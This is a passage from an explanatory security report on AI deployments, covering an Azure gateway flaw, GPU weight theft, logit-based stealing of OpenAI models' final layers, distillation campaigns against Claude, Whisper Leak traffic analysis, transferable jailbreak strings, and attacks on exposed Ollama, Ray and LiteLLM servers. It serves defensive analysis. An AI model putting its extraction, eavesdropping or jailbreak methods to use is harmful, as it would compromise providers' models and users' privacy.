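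The flaw affected most of the older "Classic" versions of the gateway. KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List* (2026), summarising CISA's description, reports that someone with no credentials could send specially crafted requests to perform administrative operations on the gateway, including operations on its stored secrets. Those secrets could include passwords for other systems, so one successful request could expose those systems too.

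Microsoft told customers in a private notice that it had identified the problem on 18 November and closed the access path the next day. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026) quotes Microsoft's admission in the notice that "customers were exposed" before it identified the flaw. NSM credits Norway's energy sector with the discovery, and Equinor with a key role in it, so a customer appears to have noticed the attack before Microsoft did.

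Microsoft also put part of the responsibility on customers. It wrote that the flaw could expose gateways that did not follow its documented security practices, including those that lacked the recommended network integration or stored secrets themselves instead of in Key Vault, Microsoft's separate service for passwords and keys. Under the shared responsibility model, customers chose where to keep their credentials, and some chose badly, but Microsoft was responsible for the faulty permission check. Better storage habits would have limited the damage without fixing the check.

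Microsoft deployed its fix centrally, but repairing the gateway did not invalidate any passwords already stolen from it. NSM told everyone using API Management to assume that their stored secrets were compromised and to replace them. Microsoft's guide tells customers to create a new credential in the system that issues it, enter it in the gateway, test that everything still works and then revoke the old one, which otherwise stays valid for anyone who stole it.

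Some customers may have heard about the gateway flaw late. It had no catalogue number until 4 December, 15 days after the fix, so scanners that search by number could not find it. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws the same day and gave US federal civilian agencies until 7 December to act. Intruder's *CVE-2026-139934* (2026) lists a score of 9.8, the highest possible when the rated damage stays within the flawed component. Nobody is known to have exploited the Foundry and AI Language flaws that scored 10.0, so the gateway flaw did more harm than any of them, as far as anyone knows.

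There is no public evidence that the attackers used the flaw to reach an AI decision tool. They could have if a vulnerable gateway held a credential for one. For instance, an attacker who stole the model service's key could have bypassed the gateway's checks and sent questions straight to the model while the key remained valid.

An air gap would have kept these attackers out, but as with Lilli, a private network might have been enough for some customers. The network integration that Microsoft recommends can place the gateway inside a private network.

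### One fix for every customer

The strongest practical argument for the cloud is that one fix protects every customer at once, as it did at McHire. Microsoft had already fixed the SRE Agent and Foundry flaws by the time customers read about them, so customers did not have to schedule the update or notice an email about it.

Ordinary software is harder to keep up to date. In September 2026 Microsoft also patched a record 974 flaws across its products. Attackers were already exploiting two of them, both in Windows, where a fix protects a computer only after it is installed. Installing fixes can take even longer on an air-gapped network, and many of the frameworks ESET studied took advantage of such delays.

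Large providers also employ more security staff than most of their customers could, and get help from outside researchers such as Tsarimi and Marot. Those researchers have good reason to test Azure, because one discovery there can protect thousands of organisations. Hardly anyone will test a single company's private server for free, and many private AI servers are exposed to the internet without a password.

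But all those staff did not stop Microsoft from releasing services with missing authentication, and a flaw in a shared service exposes every customer until someone notices. Customers also have to rely on the provider's word about whether anyone got in. For a small employer, a hosted hiring tool is probably still better maintained than anything the employer could run itself. The argument for hosting is much weaker for an intelligence agency, which can afford its own specialists. A fast repair also helps little if a foreign government has already read the agency's files.

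### Confidential computing

Even if the provider repairs a flaw quickly, its own staff, or an intruder who has taken over its machines, could read a customer's data. Encryption normally protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. But a program has to decrypt the data to work on it, so whoever controls the machine can usually read it from memory.

Confidential computing is a hardware defence against this. The processor sets aside a protected environment, encrypts that environment's portion of main memory and blocks access even from the hypervisor. To prove what is running there, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key, a process called attestation. The customer sends the key that unlocks the data only if the fingerprint matches the expected one. An employer could, in principle, have 200 résumés ranked on a provider's server without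 the provider's administrators being able to read them.

The model needs protection too. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why model weights are exposed on shared hardware. When a service starts, it copies the weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The weights stay there unchanged while the service answers perhaps millions of requests. For speed, the software stores them in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker who obtains the raw bytes can use those patterns to work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model.

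The attacker could be another tenant on a neighbouring machine, someone who controls a different GPU on the same high-speed network, or a person with physical access to the server. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which a device on the connection between the server and its GPU captured enough traffic to reconstruct a model exactly.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs offer confidential computing, which encrypts this traffic and traffic between GPUs in the same protected group. They don't encrypt the GPU's own memory, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would slow the model too much. The hardware only controls which software may read that memory, so someone who probes the chip directly could still find the weights unencrypted. Confidential computing also adds about 10–20% to response times, and one unprotected machine in a group breaks the protection. Jain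 and colleagues conclude that most models run without it.

They propose scattering the weights around the GPU's memory so that stolen bytes are hard to put back together. The method needs no new hardware, and they report almost no loss of speed. They say it is meant to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It fails if an attacker takes over the operating system that serves the model.

Physical attacks published since 2025 have exposed a weakness in the main processors too. Battering RAM defeats protections from Intel and AMD with a $50 circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to attack servers with newer DDR5 memory. The encryption in those servers always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and TEE.fail used these repetitions to recover secret keys,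 including some that Intel's chips use for attestation. A dishonest operator with such a key could falsely certify that a customer's data was in a protected environment. TEE.fail also showed that this could undermine Nvidia's GPU protections.

Both attacks require someone to open the server and install hardware, so a criminal can't carry them out remotely. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. The attacks matter to customers who distrust the data centre's staff or a government that could order the staff to cooperate.

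Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers need their provider's cooperation to adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic ones that protect against the provider itself. The owner of a hosted hiring tool would have to find a vendor that offers confidential computing, and that vendor would need a cloud provider that offers it too.

Even then, it would not have protected SRE Agent's users from the eavesdropper. The hub was designed to send out a readable stream of the agent's activity, and it sent that stream to anyone with a valid token. Encrypted memory would not have protected the stream once it left the server. Attestation could only have confirmed that the hub was running Microsoft's code, including the faulty check.

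## Copying a model through its queries and reading its encrypted traffic

Outsiders can learn secrets from a hosted AI model without breaking in, even if the provider checks every password and permission correctly. The model's answers to customers contain information about the model itself. Those answers also travel over the internet, where the size and timing of the encrypted data can reveal what a conversation is about.

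### What a list of scores reveals

To choose its next word, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Just before that step, the model has condensed the whole prompt into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden width. The final layer, a matrix of weights *W*, turns that list into scores:

*z* = *W* *g*(*p*)

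Here *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* numbers for prompt *p*, and *z* is the list of scores. The hidden width *h* is usually a few thousand, but a vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens. The 100,000 scores can't vary independently because they all depend on those few thousand numbers.

Suppose a tiny model knows four words and has a hidden width of 2. Its final layer computes each score from two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*:

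| Word | Rule in the final layer | Prompt 1 (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | Prompt 2 (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | Prompt 3 (*a* = 5, *b* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hire | *a* | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| reject | *b* | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| interview | *a* + *b* | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| wait | 2*a* − *b* | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the scores, not the rules or the values of *a* and *b*. But the scores for prompt 3 equal twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. The columns therefore have rank 2, so the outsider has learned that *h* is 2. For a real model, the rank stops rising once the outsider has collected *h* responses that are varied enough.

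The first two columns also contain the final layer in disguise:

[[1, 3], [2, 1], [3, 4], [0, 5]] = *W* × [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

The outsider knows the left side but not the small matrix on the right, which holds the hidden numbers. They therefore know *W* only up to a linear transformation, meaning they have *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. More queries can't remove all of the uncertainty, because every score would stay the same if the model swapped *a* and *b* and swapped the columns of *W* to match.

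Computers round their numbers, so a real response is never an exact mixture of earlier ones. Researchers therefore measure how much each independent direction contributes to the responses and look for a sudden drop.

### OpenAI's final layers for under $20

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The API gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to any token's score.

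The researchers added a large bonus to the scores of four tokens at a time, which pushed those four into the top five alongside the token the model normally scored highest. They compared each of the four scores with that token's score and subtracted the bonus to get the original difference. They then repeated this with the next four tokens.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
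|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of a GPT-3.5 model at 4,096. This was an educated guess. Their measurements indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because designers usually pick powers of two and faulty responses would push the measurement up.

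The final layer is a small part of a model. A model with seven billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would have about 410 million weights in its final layer, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) suggests that this is because many different inner layers produce identical outputs. In one small test network, the outputs gave no information about 87.5% of the parameters in one set of deeper weights. Khilar has not proved that the same limit applies to full-sized models.

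OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The changes made the attack harder or more expensive, but did not necessarily end it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the single most likely token. An attacker could raise a token's logit bias until the model chose it, and the bias needed would show how far the token's original score was below the top token's. This takes several queries per token instead of one query for four tokens.

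Removing logit bias would block the known methods, but developers use it to ban unwanted words and control a model's output. Providers could also add noise to the scores. In Khilar's test network, noise made the stolen layer less accurate but never hid the width. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes distortions to hide the width. They depend on a secret calculation from the model's hidden numbers, which should make it harder for an attacker to average them away by repeating a prompt.

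### Copying behaviour on an industrial scale

Someone who can't get a model's weights may still be able to copy much of what it does through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a US competitor's model without permission breaks that company's terms of use.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models by querying them. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers'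 requests to hide it.

Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers so that the grades could train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. By September, Anthropic had named seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The laboratories had allegedly used stolen credit cards and API keys,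 and had also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A provider can ban an account that sends suspicious prompts. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that sales of transcripts are harder to stop, because the original conversations may have been genuine.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

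Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic has an interest in making them, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. It also bases its attributions largely on account records that outsiders can't inspect. The advisory supports the accusations, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. Together, the advisory and Anthropic's evidence make a strong case that large-scale copying took place, but the evidence of how much the copiers gained is much weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI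 sector.

Earlier research suggested that copying a model through its queries would bring only small gains. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to imitate another model mostly picked up its style, and rarely its knowledge or abilities. Laboratories that sent millions of requests evidently expected more. They may have had reason to, because they were collecting step-by-step reasoning and grades, and they already had capable models to train.

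An attacker who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can run it at once, with no further contact with the provider. The provider cannot recall the stolen weights. Even successful distillation produces only an approximation of the model, and it requires a model to train, chips to train it on and a long series of queries, which the provider can detect and cut off partway through.

The same technique could work against a hosted hiring tool. A rival vendor with an ordinary customer account could submit thousands of invented résumés and train its own model on the rankings. An applicant with access to such a copy could privately test résumés on it until one scored well, then send that résumé to the employer. Tricks developed on one model often carry over to others. In another experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, researchers used open models to develop text strings that override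 safety training. The strings worked 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. An offline tool would prevent remote querying, but not querying by insiders.

### How packet sizes reveal a topic

The other attack needs no account, only a place from which to watch the traffic. Hosted models usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles the content but barely disguises its length:

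size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If the constant were 25 bytes, "hire" would produce a 29-byte message and "reject" 31 bytes. In 2024 researchers trained a model to guess text from these sizes. It reconstructed more than a quarter of the responses and identified the topic of more than half. Several providers then began to pad their messages or send tokens in groups. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), these measures have made the attack ineffective.

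In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise one chosen topic, even when a provider groups its tokens. This is easier than reconstructing the text. They chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.

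The researchers recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages in each answer and the time between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these records and tested them on unseen versions of the question. The score measures how well a classifier detects the topic without raising false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100% and a random one about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score for a best classifier was 71.2%, on one of Amazon's models.

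Microsoft's blog post about its paper *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists people who could be in a position to eavesdrop in this way, including a government with access to an internet provider and someone on the same Wi-Fi network. If a consultant used a tool like Lilli in a hotel, an eavesdropper might learn that the consultant was asking about a takeover, but would not see the client's documents.

### Accuracy when the topic is rare

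In the experiment, nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic almost none would be, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, they projected that the eavesdropper could catch 50% with no false alarms.

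These projections are less certain than they look. The published percentages imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. Zero false alarms in 2,300 is a good result, but the true rate could still be one in 2,300, and that would make a huge difference. Suppose an eavesdropper watches 100,000 ordinary conversations and ten about money laundering, and catches a fifth of the ten:

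| | No false alarms | One false alarm in 2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 43 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 100% | 4% |

The test was too small to distinguish between these two cases. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the projected share of correct alarms fell from 100% to 10.5% when the researchers aimed to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm in the test would explain that drop.

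McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they extrapolated, and recommend a conservative reading. They also explain that a real eavesdropper might do better, because accuracy rose as they collected more data and someone who watched the same person repeatedly could combine several weak signals. However, they tested one narrow topic, and real traffic is messier than theirs. The experiment is strong evidence that encrypted traffic reveals topics, but weak evidence that anyone could search a whole country's conversations without getting too many false alarms.

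*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists further practical obstacles. The eavesdropper needs a place on the network to record the traffic and a separately trained classifier for each provider, and the classifier gives only a probability. These obstacles matter less to a state that wants to watch one analyst or journalist than to someone searching for unknown targets.

### What providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random text of varying length to each message they stream, so the message's size no longer matches the token's length. Mistral made a similar change.

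In a test on Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. That small drop may be enough protection when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, before the fixes, the same service had a score of 93.4%. At that level, an eavesdropper trying to catch a fifth of the target conversations would have been right in only 1.5% of alarms. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk.

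Sending tokens in larger groups also helps, but not reliably. Two of Alibaba's models averaged 4.4 tokens per message and were still among the 17 most exposed. Providers can also insert fake messages, but this produces two to three times as much traffic. Customers can protect themselves by turning streaming off, so that the whole answer arrives at once, or by using a VPN.

Later work suggests that the timing and size of encrypted traffic still leak information when nobody disguises them. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, they identified the model 97.7% of the time (random guessing would give about 10%) and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, 76.7% of the time (about 17% by guessing). They could also tell which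 of ten kinds of task, such as analysing contracts, a team of AI agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. But they ran small open models on their own server, and their classifier always chose from a known list, so their results don't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

An offline tool sends nothing over the internet, so a remote eavesdropper has no traffic to record unless someone first infects the machine and sets up a covert channel. This protection matters more when the topics of the queries are secret, as they may be for an intelligence analyst, than when they are already known, as with a hiring tool that ranks applicants.

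### When the customer holds the model

Hosting a model gives its owner one large security advantage, because customers receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The weights are still at some risk there, since they sit in the memory of shared GPUs, but a customer can't simply copy the file. If the model runs on a phone or laptop, the weights must be on the device, and whoever controls it can try to extract them. That person can also query the model as often as they like, and the provider has no account to suspend.

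*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of attacks and defences for models that run entirely on a user's device. According to the review, local models offer better privacy and less exposure to network attacks because the data stays on the device. Developers usually isolate the model from the rest of the device, either in software or in a protected part of the processor, but the review found that many studies have shown ways around both.

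About a quarter of the attack studies in the review concern theft of the model or other intellectual property, as do half of the defence studies. Roughly a third of the attack studies concern inputs crafted to make a model give wrong answers, which none of the defence studies addresses. This imbalance may arise because developers want to protect their product, whereas an employer that relies on a local hiring model may care more about whether a doctored résumé can fool it.

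Strong protection is also difficult on small devices. The smallest AI systems run on simple chips with little memory. These chips can't handle some of the most robust defences, including TLS encryption, according to an earlier survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise. Phones and laptops have more capacity for these defences.

A model in a locked room is much safer than one on a million phones, because only a few known people can touch the machine. But one of them could copy the weights onto a drive in minutes. The harm would depend on the model. If the employer downloaded a public model and left it unchanged, the thief gains almost nothing, because anyone can download the same file. If a vendor spent years developing the model, the thief has the vendor's main asset. If the employer trained the model further on its own records, the stolen file could also expose past applicants. Zhou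 and colleagues report that researchers have extracted personal details from models trained in this way.

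## Self-hosted AI servers left open to the internet

An employer can keep résumés away from outside AI companies by downloading a public model and running it on its own server, but this doesn't take the hiring tool offline. If the server can be reached over the internet and has no login, strangers can use the model for free, and some serving software will also run any program they send it.

### One setting away

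Ollama, a popular free program for running downloaded models, by default accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) explains that the documented way to serve several users, such as an office sharing one powerful machine, is to change one setting so that Ollama accepts requests through every network connection the machine has. If one of those connections leads to the internet and no firewall blocks outside requests, anyone can send one, because Ollama does not require a password.

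Ray, an open-source system that spreads computing jobs across many machines, has a dashboard with no login. Its developers left the login out on purpose and expect operators to put a firewall around the group of machines. Many people run Ray in what the Ware report calls an open environment, though its developers wrote it for a closed one.

Operators don't always know that their servers are open to the internet. Containers and port forwarding (a router setting that passes outside traffic to a machine on the router's own network) can expose a program that its owner thinks is local. Logins, where they exist, are often off by default or poorly documented. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing the AI Agent* that the people who set up these servers are often individuals or small teams with little security expertise.

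### Counting 320,102 services

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to count the servers that anyone can reach. They queried FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for signs of 15 programs, such as a usual port number or the phrase "Ollama is running". By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. Just over 40% of these (129,811) used plain HTTP, which has no encryption, so anyone on the path between user and server could read the prompts and answers in full.

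To find out how many lacked a login, the researchers sent requests without credentials to a sample of each program's servers. The last column here scales each sample up to all the servers found:

| Program | Services found | Sampled servers that answered | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80%) | 125,000 |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) | 200 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14%) | 3,400 |
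| Gradio | 9,729 | 60 of 370 (16%) | 1,600 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (3%) | 170 |

Hou and colleagues give no overall share, but the same arithmetic for all 13 programs they tested gives about 133,000 services open without a login, roughly two in five of those they found. Ollama accounts for 94% of the open services.

Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75% answered a request to list their models, 57% answered a request to generate text and 28% answered a request to delete a model. The researchers say they sent only harmless requests, so the answers to deletion requests suggest, but don't prove, that a stranger could have deleted a model.

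The total of 320,102 is a poor estimate of how many organisations are at risk. About 29,000 of the services ran Jupyter Notebook or FastAPI, general programming tools that may have been unrelated to language models. More than 6,000 shared one web domain and two internet addresses. Hou and colleagues suspect someone reused a hosting template, but a large batch of decoys might look similar.

The owners are also hard to identify. More than 210,000 services had no valid domain name, and a similar number had a generic or missing name in the certificate that should show who owns the server. A search like this also cannot distinguish a student's experiment from a hiring tool that holds four years of applicants' records.

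"Self-hosted" is slightly misleading for many of these servers, because they run in the cloud. Amazon alone hosted 88,257 of the services, more than a quarter. Their operators had apparently rented the machines and installed the AI software themselves, so they were responsible for the customer's share of the security work on servers that were still on the public internet.

### Eight weeks as a decoy

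To learn what strangers do with open AI servers, Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a honeypot. A honeypot is a decoy with no real users, so nearly everyone who contacts it is scanning or attacking. InferD imitates 14 services on one machine. Nine are programs that people host themselves, including Ollama and Jupyter. The other five are hosted services such as OpenAI's API, where a visitor would need a key, which might be stolen.

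No model runs behind any of them. When a visitor asks for text, InferD picks one of 40 to 60 prewritten replies and varies a few details. When a visitor sends a program, InferD stores it and returns a plausible answer without running it. The operating system also blocks new outgoing connections, so an attacker can't use the decoy to reach anyone else. These limits make the decoy safe, but a careful visitor could work out that it is fake and leave, because its answers arrive in milliseconds and it can't solve even a simple problem.

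The decoy was online for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised it. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most visitors seemed to be making lists of exposed servers, since 71% of the addresses sent a single request and 64% of all requests were only for the front page or the list of models. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

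In a more serious attack, three addresses sent 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to various model providers. LiteLLM has a feature for testing whether an outside tool works, and on a real server that test can start a program. Each request was an attempt to use this feature to start a program that searches for credentials.

The program would have searched the server's running software, settings files and secret folders for about 80 kinds of credential, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the payment company Stripe. It would then have requested the server's identity from the cloud platform and used it to open the company's password stores. It would have sent back whatever it found in the server's ordinary reply, so an alarm that looks for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

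A second version of the program appeared three days after the first and could also collect credentials from Azure and from Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, so somebody was evidently still improving it. The first version came from a mobile network in Tunisia and the second from two rented servers in Germany. All three sources sent the same unusual software label, which suggests that they used the same tool, but not necessarily that a single attacker controlled them.

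Hammouchi and Lenzini caution that one server over eight weeks can't show how common such attacks are. Nobody used the fake keys they planted, and no AI agent held a long session with the decoy. They attribute this mainly to their set-up, since they had not left the keys where thieves look for them. But other decoys support the main finding. Wiz ran its own for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and similar software, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

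### Gateways full of keys

Decoys record only attempted attacks, but Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) describe three successful break-ins in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*.

In the first, the attackers took a LiteLLM gateway's keys for model providers, its master key and its database password. They used that password to copy more keys, including those LiteLLM had issued to the company's own users. They also mined cryptocurrency, removed a rival's mining software and left themselves a way back in.

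The second was at a server running RAGFlow, which looks up documents for a language model much as Lilli does. The attackers changed the application so that it sent them a copy of every provider key staff entered from then on. If the owner had replaced a stolen key, the attackers would have received the new one too.

The third attack targeted Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks. The attackers probably bypassed its login, then used it to run their commands. They read passwords belonging to other containers on the same machine and, again, mined cryptocurrency.

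A company sets up a gateway such as LiteLLM so that its developers don't each need a key for every provider. The gateway puts all the keys in one place, and a stolen key works from anywhere until someone cancels it. The company could therefore lose control of its accounts with hosted providers even if it runs the gateway in its own server room.

Microsoft sells the security software that recorded these attacks. Gund and Maniath do not name the victims, and three cases are little evidence of how often such attacks happen. But the accounts are detailed, and the attack on LiteLLM closely resembles what InferD caught. Gund and Maniath advise operators to keep management pages off the public internet, give each team its own key with a spending limit, and allow outgoing connections only to the services a gateway needs.

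### ShadowRay

Attackers were stealing computing power from open AI servers well before LiteLLM became a target. In March 2024 the security company Oligo revealed ShadowRay, which it calls the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. The attackers found Ray dashboards on the internet and submitted jobs to them, as any user could. Thousands of servers had been running attackers' mining software or leaking passwords and data.

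*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread their software to every machine in a cluster. They favoured clusters with Nvidia A100s, powerful GPUs that each cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, or about $17,000 to $23,000 a month for eight.

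The attackers also tried to avoid detection. They used only about 60% of a machine's processors and hid their GPU use, so Ray's dashboard could show 0% use while mining software filled much of the GPU's memory. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's miners. When GitLab, a code-sharing site, removed the attackers' account on 5 November, they moved to its competitor GitHub within days.

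An intruder could use this access for more harmful things than mining. Someone who can run any program on a cluster that ranks job applicants could probably read the résumés or change the rankings.

Ray's developers dispute that any of this is a flaw. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, and they say it is not meant for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment". The main US vulnerability database lists it as a flaw anyway. The developers are right that Ray was working as designed, but the second campaign shows that a warning in the documentation was not enough. Because of the dispute, there was no fixed version to install when Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote, so an operator who applied every update would have remained exposed. Hou and colleagues recommend that developers make such software local by default and require a login for its most powerful functions, which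 would protect people who never read the warning.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys, and the two researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Seven months earlier, Hou and colleagues had found 365 services running Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models. The figures aren't directly comparable because the teams used different search engines and looked for different parts of Ray, but such a large gap is a good reason to distrust any single count of exposed servers.

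### Running models at the victim's expense

A company without an open server can also lose computing power if someone breaks into its cloud account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one such case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China, of installing open-weight models (models anyone can download) inside cloud systems the group had broken into. Google had already tied the group to a years-long campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

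When spies run their own copy of a model on someone else's machines, the victim pays for the computing, but the spies may value the secrecy more. No provider can check their prompts or close their account, and any investigation would lead first to the victim.

Ordinary criminals do this for money. In April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to rent GPU machines at a victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cloud bills from such thefts in the hundreds of thousands and describes underground markets for credentials to AI services.

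### Who patches, who watches and who notices

The operator of a self-hosted AI server has to find out about a flaw, work out whether it applies and install the update, whereas the provider of a managed service installs the fixes itself, as Microsoft did for Azure's customers. Brandefense, a security vendor, reports that on 8 June 2026 CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw as actively exploited, and that version 1.83.7 fixes it. In late August, Gund and Maniath were still urging operators to update.

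Ordinary security scanners are less useful than usual for self-hosted AI servers. Yang and colleagues point out that many scanners have no record of AI software, so they can't identify it on a network. Some AI projects also number their releases in ways that scanners can't compare. For example, a release called "b7824" doesn't fit the usual pattern that scanners use to check whether a version is older than the fix.

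Updates can also introduce malware. A criminal group poisoned LiteLLM itself in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Staff could just as easily carry a poisoned update to an offline server, although malware there would have no network connection for sending the keys out.

A managed provider has staff who monitor its systems day and night, but a small firm with one AI server probably doesn't unless it pays for monitoring. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed a customer's LiteLLM gateway, on a rented Amazon machine, mining cryptocurrency. Without outside monitoring, the customer might not have noticed until the bill arrived. The gateway also had permission to use Amazon's hosted AI models. The next day Darktrace saw suspicious activity involving the account's credentials but could not confirm a connection to the mining, according to SecurityBuzz's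 *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* finds that in the second half of 2025 attackers got in through software that customers had failed to patch and firewall rules that customers had set too loosely, while Google's own infrastructure stayed secure. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the cases here. In the November 2026 attack on Azure's gateway, however, the flaw was Microsoft's, and a customer seems to have noticed it first. That attack came about a year after the period Google studied, so it doesn't contradict the report, but it does mean that customers can't leave all the monitoring to their provider.

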